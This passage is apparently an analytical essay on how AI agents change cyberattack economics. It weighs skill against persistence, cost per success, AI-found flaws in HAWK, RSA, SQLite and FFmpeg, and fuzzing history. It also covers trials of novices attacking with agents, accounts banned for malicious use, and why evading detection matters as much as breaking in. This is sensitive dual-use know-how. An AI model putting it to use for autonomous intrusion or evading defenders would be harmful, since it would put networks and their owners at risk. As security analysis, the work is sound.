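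Software makers are finding very large numbers of unknown flaws. Richard Horne said in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin quotes him as saying that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Attackers could presumably use similar models to find new zero-days in the same code, though the makers would be finding and fixing some of the same flaws.

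### Two results from cryptography

Cryptography researchers publish their methods and records, so it is easier to tell what people already knew. Two results from 2026 show how differently AI can contribute.

HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The designers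 withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

The RSA records of September 2026 required no such discovery. RSA is an old and widely used form of encryption that is secure only while nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms the public key. Researchers measure progress by factoring a published series of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), from the website PostQuantum.com, reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the help of its agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the humans had idle machines to run it on.

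Defenders have to respond to the two results differently. People have long known that short RSA keys become weaker as computers improve, and defenders can switch to longer keys or another system. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. But nobody could have prepared for the attack on HAWK by following good practice, because the experts whose job was to find such problems had missed this one.

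HAWK is the better example of novel capability, but repetition played some part there too, since sixty hours and $100,000 allowed many attempts. A human expert was also involved. The RSA work was not entirely mechanical either, because moving complicated software to a different kind of processor takes real engineering ability. However, more computing power would eventually have broken the RSA record with published methods, whereas running the published attacks on HAWK for longer would never have revealed the new one.

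### Well-defended networks and highly autonomous agents

The strategic argument for taking skill seriously concerns highly autonomous agents rather than today's criminals. Such agents could plan and run a whole operation against a defended network without a human operator. Some governments can already break into these networks, but their experts are scarce, and each operation occupies some of them for a long time. If an agent could do the experts' work, the number of operations would no longer depend on how many experts a government employs, and groups with no experts could attempt such operations too.

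Against this kind of target, repetition has a limit that the earlier arithmetic left out. Failed attempts can alert the defenders, who may then shut the attacker out for good. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that after each failure the defenders detect the attacker and shut it out with probability d. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed with probability

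s / (s + d(1 − s)).

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 10% chance of detection after each failure gets in only about 9% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. If there is no chance of detection, the same attacker eventually succeeds. With the 10% chance of detection, raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 10% lifts the overall chance to about 53%. Reducing the chance of detection from 10% to 1% instead lifts it to about 50%.

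The numbers are made up, and a real attacker may be able to return from elsewhere after defenders shut it out. But the formula shows why persistence that works well against unmonitored systems could fail against monitored ones, and why skill at avoiding detection can be as valuable as skill at breaking in.

It also shows where the evidence is weakest. On Zero Energy, d was close to zero because nobody was there to respond. Some of Irregular's shorter tasks cover evasion, but solving a well-defined evasion puzzle is much easier than hiding from a security team for days. The NCSC thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable, which suggests that d is still fairly high. AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", but it is still unknown whether the models could break into a hardened network while somebody was trying to stop them.

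### Do attackers need this much skill?

Those who think persistence matters more can accept nearly all of this and reply that few attackers need new skill. Criminals want money, and plenty of organisations that can pay have left a password exposed. If an old technique works, a criminal gains nothing by using an original one and risks revealing the new technique to defenders. Rob Joyce made a similar point about government hackers.

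The recorded attacks fit this reply, since the NCSC found only familiar weaknesses in the cases it described in November. Those attackers' victims were not all small and careless. Martin notes that the attack framework Artex was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission. The models that reached real systems during tests also relied mostly on basic methods, Martin reports, although they had more skill available than the criminals did.

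The reply is convincing for attackers who can choose their victims, but weaker for those who want one particular network whose owner has fixed the known weaknesses. Such attackers are a minority, but they include the ones governments worry about most.

The attack record also reflects which tools attackers could get, and the criminals in the NCSC's account did not have the unrestricted models that AISI tested. If open models do catch up in 2027, criminals will for the first time be able to choose between old weaknesses and original research, and their choice will be much better evidence of what they need than anything recorded so far. They may also use the new skill when they don't need it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168, so an attacker could afford to try original research on a target that would not have justified a week of an expert's time.

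## The case that falling cost joins the two

An attacker considering original research on a target has to weigh the cost of trying against the value of a break-in. Some people think this comparison explains more about AI agents than either persistence or skill does alone. They argue that skill and persistence multiply each other's effects. A more skilful agent succeeds more often, which lowers the cost of each success, and that cost determines how many attempts are worth paying for.

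### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, proposes a simple measure. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. An attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, so the expected cost per success is

c / p.

In a hypothetical example, one agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while a better one costs $20 and succeeds 20% of the time. The first costs $1,000 per success on average and the better one $100, so an attacker with $10,000 could expect 10 successes from the first and 100 from the better one. If the better agent's price then halved, the attacker could expect 200 successes from it with the same budget.

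These are averages, so an unlucky attacker may pay much more. If p is zero, no budget helps. Irregular therefore treats a task that no run has solved as a likely sign of a real limit, but wants evaluators to publish how much they spent before giving up. A failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of a limit than a failure after $2.

A task with a higher success rate can still cost more per success. A leading model solved one of Irregular's challenges in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 per run, and another in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run. Each success therefore cost an average of $224 on the first challenge and $965 on the second.

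A cheap model can sometimes match a more skilled one by taking more steps. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on 39 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of them, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, solved 76.1%. DeepSeek used its tools about four times as often per task but cost $1.03 per solved task, compared with $3.18 for Opus.

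A low price doesn't always compensate for a lack of skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network, a full run cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices, but V4-Pro made less progress. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but none of them would complete the attack if V4-Pro could never get past a certain step.

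The claim that skill and persistence multiply also has some direct support. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, newer models gained more than older ones from larger token budgets, which suggests that more skilful models benefit more from persistence. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew and then rose, probably because the extra money went on runs that had already gone wrong.

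### Attacker scarcity

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have been safe only because skilled attackers were few, a condition it calls "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees may have weak defences and still face little risk of an expert break-in, because the experts have more valuable targets. Large companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts. If agents make the expert steps cheap, both kinds of company lose some of this protection. Irregular adds that an agent can have this effect without carrying out a whole attack, as long as it speeds up the steps that used to require a specialist.

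The economic reasoning is older than AI agents. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that even if the world had two million attackers, internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. He called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". Some attacks, such as mass phishing emails, cost hardly any more when the number of victims doubles. Others require separate work on each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who do this work have to pick victims of above-average value, which helps explain why most people escape harm despite poor security.

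Agents make the separate work much cheaper. They don't make it free, and attacking twice as many victims still costs about twice as much.

The same scarcity has limited governments. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has been the main obstacle to achieving strategic results with cyberattacks, and that AI will change this mainly by easing the shortage. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) similarly predicts that AI will turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities".

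A shortage of attackers plausibly explains why so many poorly defended organisations have escaped expert attacks, but Irregular doesn't measure how much this shortage protected them. Some may have escaped because they had little worth stealing, and cheaper attacks would weaken that protection much less.

### Heelan's experiment

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported an experiment in which money largely determined what agents could do. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in a small program that runs JavaScript and asked them to write working exploits. He varied the protections in place and what the exploit had to achieve.

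The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. They solved most of the challenges in under an hour, and the token limit Heelan set for each run came to about $30 with Opus. The hardest challenge took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and about $50. He put the true cost nearer $150, because he was running four agents in parallel.

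As the challenges got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more tokens, and his budget ran out before he reached the limit of what the models could do. This is the main basis for his forecast that tokens will become the limit on attacking groups.

Heelan gives two caveats. The program was at least ten times smaller and simpler than its equivalents in Chrome and Firefox, and the exploits relied on known flaws and gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than breaking any protection in a new way. But the complete chains of steps were new. Heelan couldn't find GPT-5.2's approach to the hardest challenge written down anywhere, though he suspected that some professionals already knew it. The agents found these new combinations of known gaps through a great deal of paid trial and error, so it would be hard to credit either persistence or cleverness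 alone.

Heelan thinks money can buy results in this way only if an agent can search for solutions without human help and check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions, and the agent can practise on its own copy of the program. He says his experiment provides less information about work in a live network, where one wrong step can end the search.

### Novices with chatbots and with agents

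If agents make expert work cheap, people without expertise should be able to buy it. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested this in two stages.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models as chatbots, and the rest had no AI access. The tasks formed three attack chains, which covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. AI access made little difference that the researchers could distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

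RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The human participants had up to eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is a reasonable inference, but no new novices took part, and nobody was defending the systems. A real novice might misread the result, give up early or choose a target that the agent can't handle. The models also improved between the two stages, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from letting the AI act on its own.

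On the harder chains, a novice with a chatbot had almost no chance of success, so trying for longer would have achieved very little. A novice with an agent, however, could apparently expect to succeed on the first or second try, for a few dollars. The agent's skill made persistence useful to people who would previously have gained very little from it.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It found that experts got better results from AI because they wrote more detailed prompts, while less skilled users tended to repeat their requests in the hope of a better answer, with little success. Some beginners did learn enough from the AI to solve challenges they could not have solved otherwise. However, these people were working alongside an AI, and a user's lack of skill may matter less when an agent does the whole task.

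### Orchestration in 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential harm.

The attackers' own technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

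Guru and colleagues conclude that what separates high-risk from low-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". Orchestration here means building software around a model so that it can carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide for itself what to do next. This lets an attacker repeat a skilled attack for little more than the price of the tokens, because a person no longer has to direct every step. That person's time may cost far more than the model.

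The study measured the technical skill of the people, and the model had plenty of its own, so the results don't show that skill has stopped mattering. The conclusion about orchestration also rests largely on the one espionage group. And because the score includes the model's contribution, attackers who delegated more to the model would tend to score higher whatever their other qualities.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic says better detection may explain some of the increase. Most accounts still used the model mainly to prepare attacks, and only 54 used it to move through a victim's network. Orchestration may also soon stop distinguishing attackers from one another, because the free attack frameworks that the NCSC described provide it ready-made.

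### Costs that cheaper models leave in place

A break-in is worth nothing to a criminal until it produces money, and Herley argues that getting the money is often harder than breaking in. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves with plenty of stolen passwords still need people to pass the money on, and such people are hard to recruit. If a break-in costs $1,000 and turning it into money costs another $5,000, cutting the cost of the break-in to $100 would lower the total by only 15%.

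Models may reduce this cost too. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could find valuable information in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. Processing the emails cost between $60 and $100 with the cheapest models and $1.50 with the tool. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged some attacks of this kind still too expensive to use widely, but expected falling prices to change that.

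Getting caught also costs money. If one attempt in ten exposes equipment that costs the attacker $1,000 to replace, a $10 attempt costs $110 on average. At a 1% success rate, the cost per success rises from $1,000 to $11,000, and halving the price of the model would save less than 5%. Irregular accepts that cost per success is a poor guide when a failed attempt has serious consequences or prevents another attempt by the same route.

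Layered defences can also outweigh very large price cuts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target with n defences, each of which fails with the same probability, here called q. If the defences fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability q^n. The cost per success is then

c / q^n.

If each defence stops half of the attempts that reach it, ten more defences multiply the cost per success by 1,024, enough to cancel a thousandfold fall in the price of an attempt.

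Greater skill is harder to offset. If a better agent gets past each of ten layers of defence 80% of the time instead of 50%, its cost per success falls about 110 times at the same price per attempt. So skill matters more than price against a target with many layers, and about as much as price against a target with one weak layer.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they find a way past a defence, it stays beaten. The number of attempts they need grows only in proportion to the number of defences, and the defender has to catch them while they are still trying. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to beat, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The chance that even one of them gets past all 15 is still below 5%. He presents this as a simplified model, and few real networks have 15 defences that fail independently, since one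 stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past several at once.

### Does this answer the question or dissolve it?

If skill and persistence multiply each other's effects, as the cost argument implies, it makes little sense to ask what share of an agent's success comes from each, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

We can work out how much of a fall in the cost per success came from a higher success rate and how much from cheaper attempts, just as we can work out how much of an increase in a rectangle's area came from making it wider. In the invented example at the start, the better agent's higher success rate cut the cost per success twentyfold and its higher price doubled it, so skill explains the whole improvement. For the tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, the entire saving came from the lower cost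 of an attempt.

The cost of an attempt depends partly on skill, so even this division isn't exact. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but the newer one cost less than half as much. It also took about a third of the time, so some of the saving probably came from wasting less effort.

The cost argument also leaves out how an attack succeeded. A break-in that used a leaked password and one that used a zero-day count equally as successes, although the victim could have prevented the first by changing the password. Cost per success is therefore more useful for predicting how many attacks there will be than for deciding what defenders should fix. Finding out whether agents can do something new still requires looking at the individual attacks.

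### Smaller targets as a test

If the cost argument is right, attackers will start doing individual work on victims who were previously not worth the trouble when prices fall, even if the agents become no more skilful and the victims' defences stay the same. Neither of the other two explanations predicts this. If persistence were the whole explanation, agents would keep finding victims wherever known weaknesses exist, whatever those victims were worth, and if skill were, the new victims would mostly be well-defended organisations that earlier attackers couldn't enter.

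Carlini and colleagues make a similar prediction about software. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular programs. Cheap models could make it worthwhile to look for simple flaws in thousands of obscure programs. They could also let criminals tailor an attack to each victim, which used to be practical only for a few valuable targets.

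Attackers should also prefer the cheapest model that can do the job over the best one available. The criminals in the NCSC's account used cheap open models or illegally resold access, but this is weak evidence of such a preference because they couldn't freely use the strongest models.

Models that anyone can download are getting good enough to attack small targets. NIST reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. NIST takes this as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gives it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the cost of a success, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and an attacker might need two or three runs per success or several hundred.

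To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to compare the size of victims before and after a large fall in price. Reports to government agencies may be a poor source, because small organisations are probably less likely to notice a break-in or report it. Insurance claims might be better, since a firm has to report its loss to be paid.

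## Does more trying find new flaws? The evidence from fuzzing

When each attempt takes fewer resources, an attacker can make more of them, but this helps only if the extra attempts find new flaws. Software testers have been collecting evidence on this since the late 1980s through fuzzing, which means testing programs with automatically generated inputs. The simplest kind of fuzzing uses no knowledge of the program, so its results show what persistence can achieve without skill.

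### Random input and UNIX utilities

One stormy night, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line, and the rain kept adding stray characters to what he typed. Noise on the line was normal, but he was surprised that it crashed ordinary programs.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned this accident into an experiment. They wrote a program that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters and fed them to 88 utilities on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. Utilities are the standard programs that come with an operating system, such as text editors and compilers. A utility failed if it crashed or hung, and the researchers didn't check whether its output was correct.

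Between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed on each of the six versions they tested at length, some of which had already gone through commercial testing. One failure came from the same programming practice that had let the Internet worm of 1988 into computers. Random input could therefore find the kind of mistake that attackers use. Reviewers were hostile, and the study did not appear until 1990.

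*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) describes a 2020 repeat of the experiment on three current systems. Miller's group had also tested Linux in 1995 and macOS in 2006.

| Year | System | Utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Six versions of UNIX | 24% to 33% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 2006 | macOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% (9 of 74) |
| 2020 | macOS | 16% (12 of 76) |
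| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% (15 of 78) |

The failure rates on Linux and macOS went up, but the researchers also used much larger inputs in 2020. Three of the nine failures on Linux needed an input larger than any in the earlier studies. Without those three, the Linux rate would be 8%, about the same as in 1995.

Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again, though none for the same reason. Some of the flaws dated from 1994, so anyone could have found them with a simple random test at any time in the following 25 years. This supports one premise of the persistence argument, that easily found flaws can survive for decades because nobody bothers to look.

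Fuzzing can still break programs that have been in wide use for years. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals, then fuzzed these and the latest human-written versions. Some of the human-written programs failed. The AI-written ones failed less often, although they were more likely to hang.

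### What feedback adds

Purely random input often fails a program's first checks. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular characters, each with 256 possible values. A random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing, so the code behind the check goes untested. Miller's group ran into this problem in 1995 when it sent random messages to programs with graphical windows. Most of the messages got no further than the code that handled their format. Miller and colleagues recall that as the group made the messages more like valid ones, the messages reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs.

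A coverage-guided fuzzer makes this kind of progress automatically by recording which parts of the program run on each input. It starts with a few sample inputs, picks one, changes it slightly at random and runs the program on it. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes, and otherwise discards it. It repeats this process, often more than a thousand times a second.

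In the example above, suppose the program checks the four characters one at a time, so that each correct one makes a little more code run. The fuzzer can then keep each correct character it finds. If it always changes the right position, it needs about 256 tries per character, or roughly 1,000 in all. Random guessing would need about four million times as many.

This takes very little intelligence. The fuzzer records that something new happened, but not what the program does or why the input mattered. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this limitation "adaptivity without semantic grounding".

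Even so, feedback accounts for much of the improvement over random testing. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran 32 fuzzers in parallel. Coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries gained little more from the extra machines than purely random ones did. When all 32 could build on any useful input that one of them had found, they covered far more code. The number of machines was the same, so the difference came from building on earlier results.

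However, coverage is an imperfect guide. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) found in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* that the fuzzer that reaches the most code may not be the one that finds the most bugs. A line of code can run correctly millions of times and fail only under a rare combination of conditions. If the steps toward that combination don't run any new code, coverage doesn't show that the fuzzer is getting closer.

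### Fuzzing on an industrial scale

In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. By 2020, according to Böhme and Falk, Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. By 2022, some companies were fuzzing on more than 100,000 machines.

Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) puts OSS-Fuzz's total at tens of thousands of bugs as of July 2026. Many bugs are no use to an attacker, so the number of security flaws is smaller. OSS-Fuzz helped developers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in its first eight years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

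But a fuzzer can test only code that has a fuzz target, a short program that passes the generated inputs to that code. In August 2023, Google began using language models to write these targets. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the new targets extended testing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. They led to the discovery of 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, an encryption library that most secure websites rely on. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google said that the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

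In these cases the language model decided where to look, and an ordinary fuzzer tried the inputs. A team called FuzzingBrain has had similar results by checking existing fuzzing targets for mistakes. The team's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them found through such checks. When the team repaired some broken targets, it found another OpenSSL flaw, which was 25 years old. An old flaw in "heavily fuzzed" software may therefore have survived because nobody had run a working fuzzer on that code, so finding it doesn't necessarily show that the finder was especially clever.

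### The price of the next new flaw

Böhme and Falk asked what a tester gains by adding machines once the fuzzer is running properly. They ran two leading coverage-guided fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time. They then simulated thousands of machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, as if all the machines shared every discovery instantly. Real machines would do somewhat worse, so their estimates are optimistic.

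Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. At that rate, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in almost six hours. Finding more bugs in a fixed time took far more machines, because each additional bug required multiplying their number.

Suppose that one machine finds ten bugs in a program in 24 hours, and that each doubling of the machines adds one more bug.

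| Machines | Bugs found in 24 hours | Time to find the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 11 | 12 hours |
| 32 | 15 | 45 minutes |
| 1,024 | 20 | 84 seconds |
| 1,048,576 | 30 | Less than a tenth of a second |

Finding the eleventh bug takes one extra machine, the twentieth takes 512 and the thirtieth takes more than half a million. Böhme and Falk give a similar example at Google's scale. If 25,000 machines had stopped finding anything and 2.5 million then found five critical bugs in a month, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in the same time.

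This happens because the easy bugs go first. Each bug has its own probability of turning up on any one input. If bug i has probability p_i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n],

which is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, added up over all the bugs. Imagine that the first bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the second once in 2,000, the third once in 4,000, and so on. After a few thousand inputs the fuzzer has probably found the first two. From then on, triggering them again adds nothing, and each further bug takes about twice as many inputs as the last.

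The result depends on bugs differing greatly in difficulty, and Böhme and Falk's data fit that pattern, with a few very easy bugs and many very hard ones. If every bug were equally hard to find, or only one were left, doubling the machines could nearly double the chance of success.

The simple formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent. In purely random fuzzing this is true, since the generator ignores earlier inputs. Returns still fall because some bugs are much easier to find than others, a difference that the average success rate hides. The formula works for one particular flaw, but it greatly underestimates how long the next new flaw will take to appear.

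Persistence finds many more flaws when an attacker spreads it across many programs. In the example above, 1,024 machines working on one program find 20 bugs. If each machine worked on a different program, and all the programs had as many bugs as the first, they would find 10,240. Böhme and Falk quote a reader who reached the same conclusion, that "fuzzing everything a little" should be a lucrative way to find the easy flaws. In a well-tested program, defenders have found and fixed those flaws before the attacker starts looking.

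Brute persistence works very well for finding flaws a tool can already reach, but very poorly for finding new ones in software that others have searched thoroughly. Böhme and Falk concluded that testers who stop finding bugs need smarter fuzzers. Cornelius Aschermann, a researcher they quote, noted that better feedback can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude.

But a smarter tool may help only temporarily. If it made every bug 1,024 times as likely to turn up on each input, it would have the same effect as using 1,024 times as many machines. In the example, it would find ten more bugs, and after that each new bug would again require doubling the number of machines. To do better, a tool would have to easily find some flaws that are very hard for a fuzzer to find. If AI models can do this, they offer more than a faster version of the same search.

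### Flaws that years of fuzzing missed

In October 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program that both Google and its own developers already fuzzed. Google Project Zero (2024) reports that SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The researchers had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. The agent read the code, formed a theory, tried a test that failed and then built another. The flaw it demonstrated was slightly different from the one it set out to find.

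The team then tried to find the same flaw with AFL, one of the most popular coverage-guided fuzzers, but didn't find it in 150 hours of processor time. Making the task easier helped little, and AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only when started from an input very close to the one that triggers it. AFL had found plenty of bugs in SQLite in 2015, but the team thought it had since reached a "natural saturation point", as Böhme and Falk's result would predict.

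The comparison isn't entirely fair to fuzzing. The regular fuzzing of SQLite had missed the flaw partly because one setup left out the relevant component and another used an older version of the code. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, since a random change usually makes a query invalid. The Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer written for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent. But their agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now a very old model. According to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw by July 2025, this time in released versions, and Google said the agent found it before attackers could exploit it.

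A flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, is better evidence that a model can find what fuzzing misses. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call FFmpeg one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, and note that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw there. A 2010 rewrite had turned a mistake from 2003 into a vulnerability, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it since.

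Carlini and colleagues don't rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model found a flaw that persistent testing had missed, but an attacker might have had little use for it.

Finding it also took persistence. Anthropic ran the model several hundred times on FFmpeg, at a cost of about $10,000, and found several other important flaws. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an outsider crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

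In these thousand runs, Anthropic told each agent to concentrate on a different file, after having the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Carlini and colleagues say that without this division of labour, the agents might have found the same bug hundreds of times. So models, like fuzzers, keep finding the bugs that are easy for them to find. The search succeeded partly because the attempts were spread out and partly because of the model's judgement about where to look.

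### Same number of tries, different models

Comparing models that get the same number of attempts helps separate skill from persistence. Anthropic did this with about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input, and graded the worst crash the model caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program).

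| Grade of crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

With the same number of runs, Mythos Preview caused somewhat more than twice as many minor crashes as either older model. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while neither older model took full control of any. These gains came from replacing the model, whereas doubling the number of bugs a fuzzer finds in well-tested software might require an enormous number of extra machines.

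This doesn't prove that different flaws are easy for Mythos Preview. A model that was better at everything could produce the same pattern if the older models had already caused most of the easy crashes. The higher grades also depend on what a model can do with a flaw once it has found one, so the jump from zero to ten may reflect better exploit writing more than better discovery. Carlini and colleagues found a similar jump in exploit writing alone. Given flaws in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had found, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

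The FFmpeg and SQLite cases are better evidence of a difference in kind, because fuzzers had run on the same software for years without finding those flaws. It is still unclear whether the effort needed to find new flaws rises as steeply for AI models as it does for fuzzers. A model may find the flaws that are easy for it and then need twice as many runs for each new one. Researchers could test this by repeatedly doubling one model's runs on the same program and counting the new flaws each time, as Böhme and Falk did for fuzzers.

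AI agents have not made fuzzing obsolete either. Kilian and Ingram argue that AI scanners often report flaws that don't exist, and that most projects couldn't afford to run leading models continuously over a large body of code. OSS-Fuzz is free for those projects and raises almost no false alarms, since a crash proves that something went wrong.

### Could smaller models have found them?

Some people think the search system around the model is the important part, and that cheaper models could find the same flaws by looking in more places. Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small or inexpensive models the code behind some of Anthropic's best-known discoveries. All eight spotted a serious 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The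 OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the eight fully explained it at the first attempt, though another explained most of it.

Fort concludes that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more bugs than a brilliant one who has to guess where to look. This is the same argument for persistence, with a moderately skilled searcher in place of a fuzzer. He also found that no model was consistently best. One that assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly rated the flawed OpenBSD code as safe. If models have different blind spots, an attacker might find more flaws by running several different models than by running one model many times, because every run of the same model could miss the same flaw.

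The test's main weakness is that Fort showed the models the relevant code, sometimes with hints about what to consider, whereas Anthropic's model had to find it in a large codebase by itself. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what the small models would achieve in a fully independent search, though he argues that a good search system would narrow down the code in much the same way. He also didn't test the FFmpeg flaw, so his results don't show whether small models could find it.

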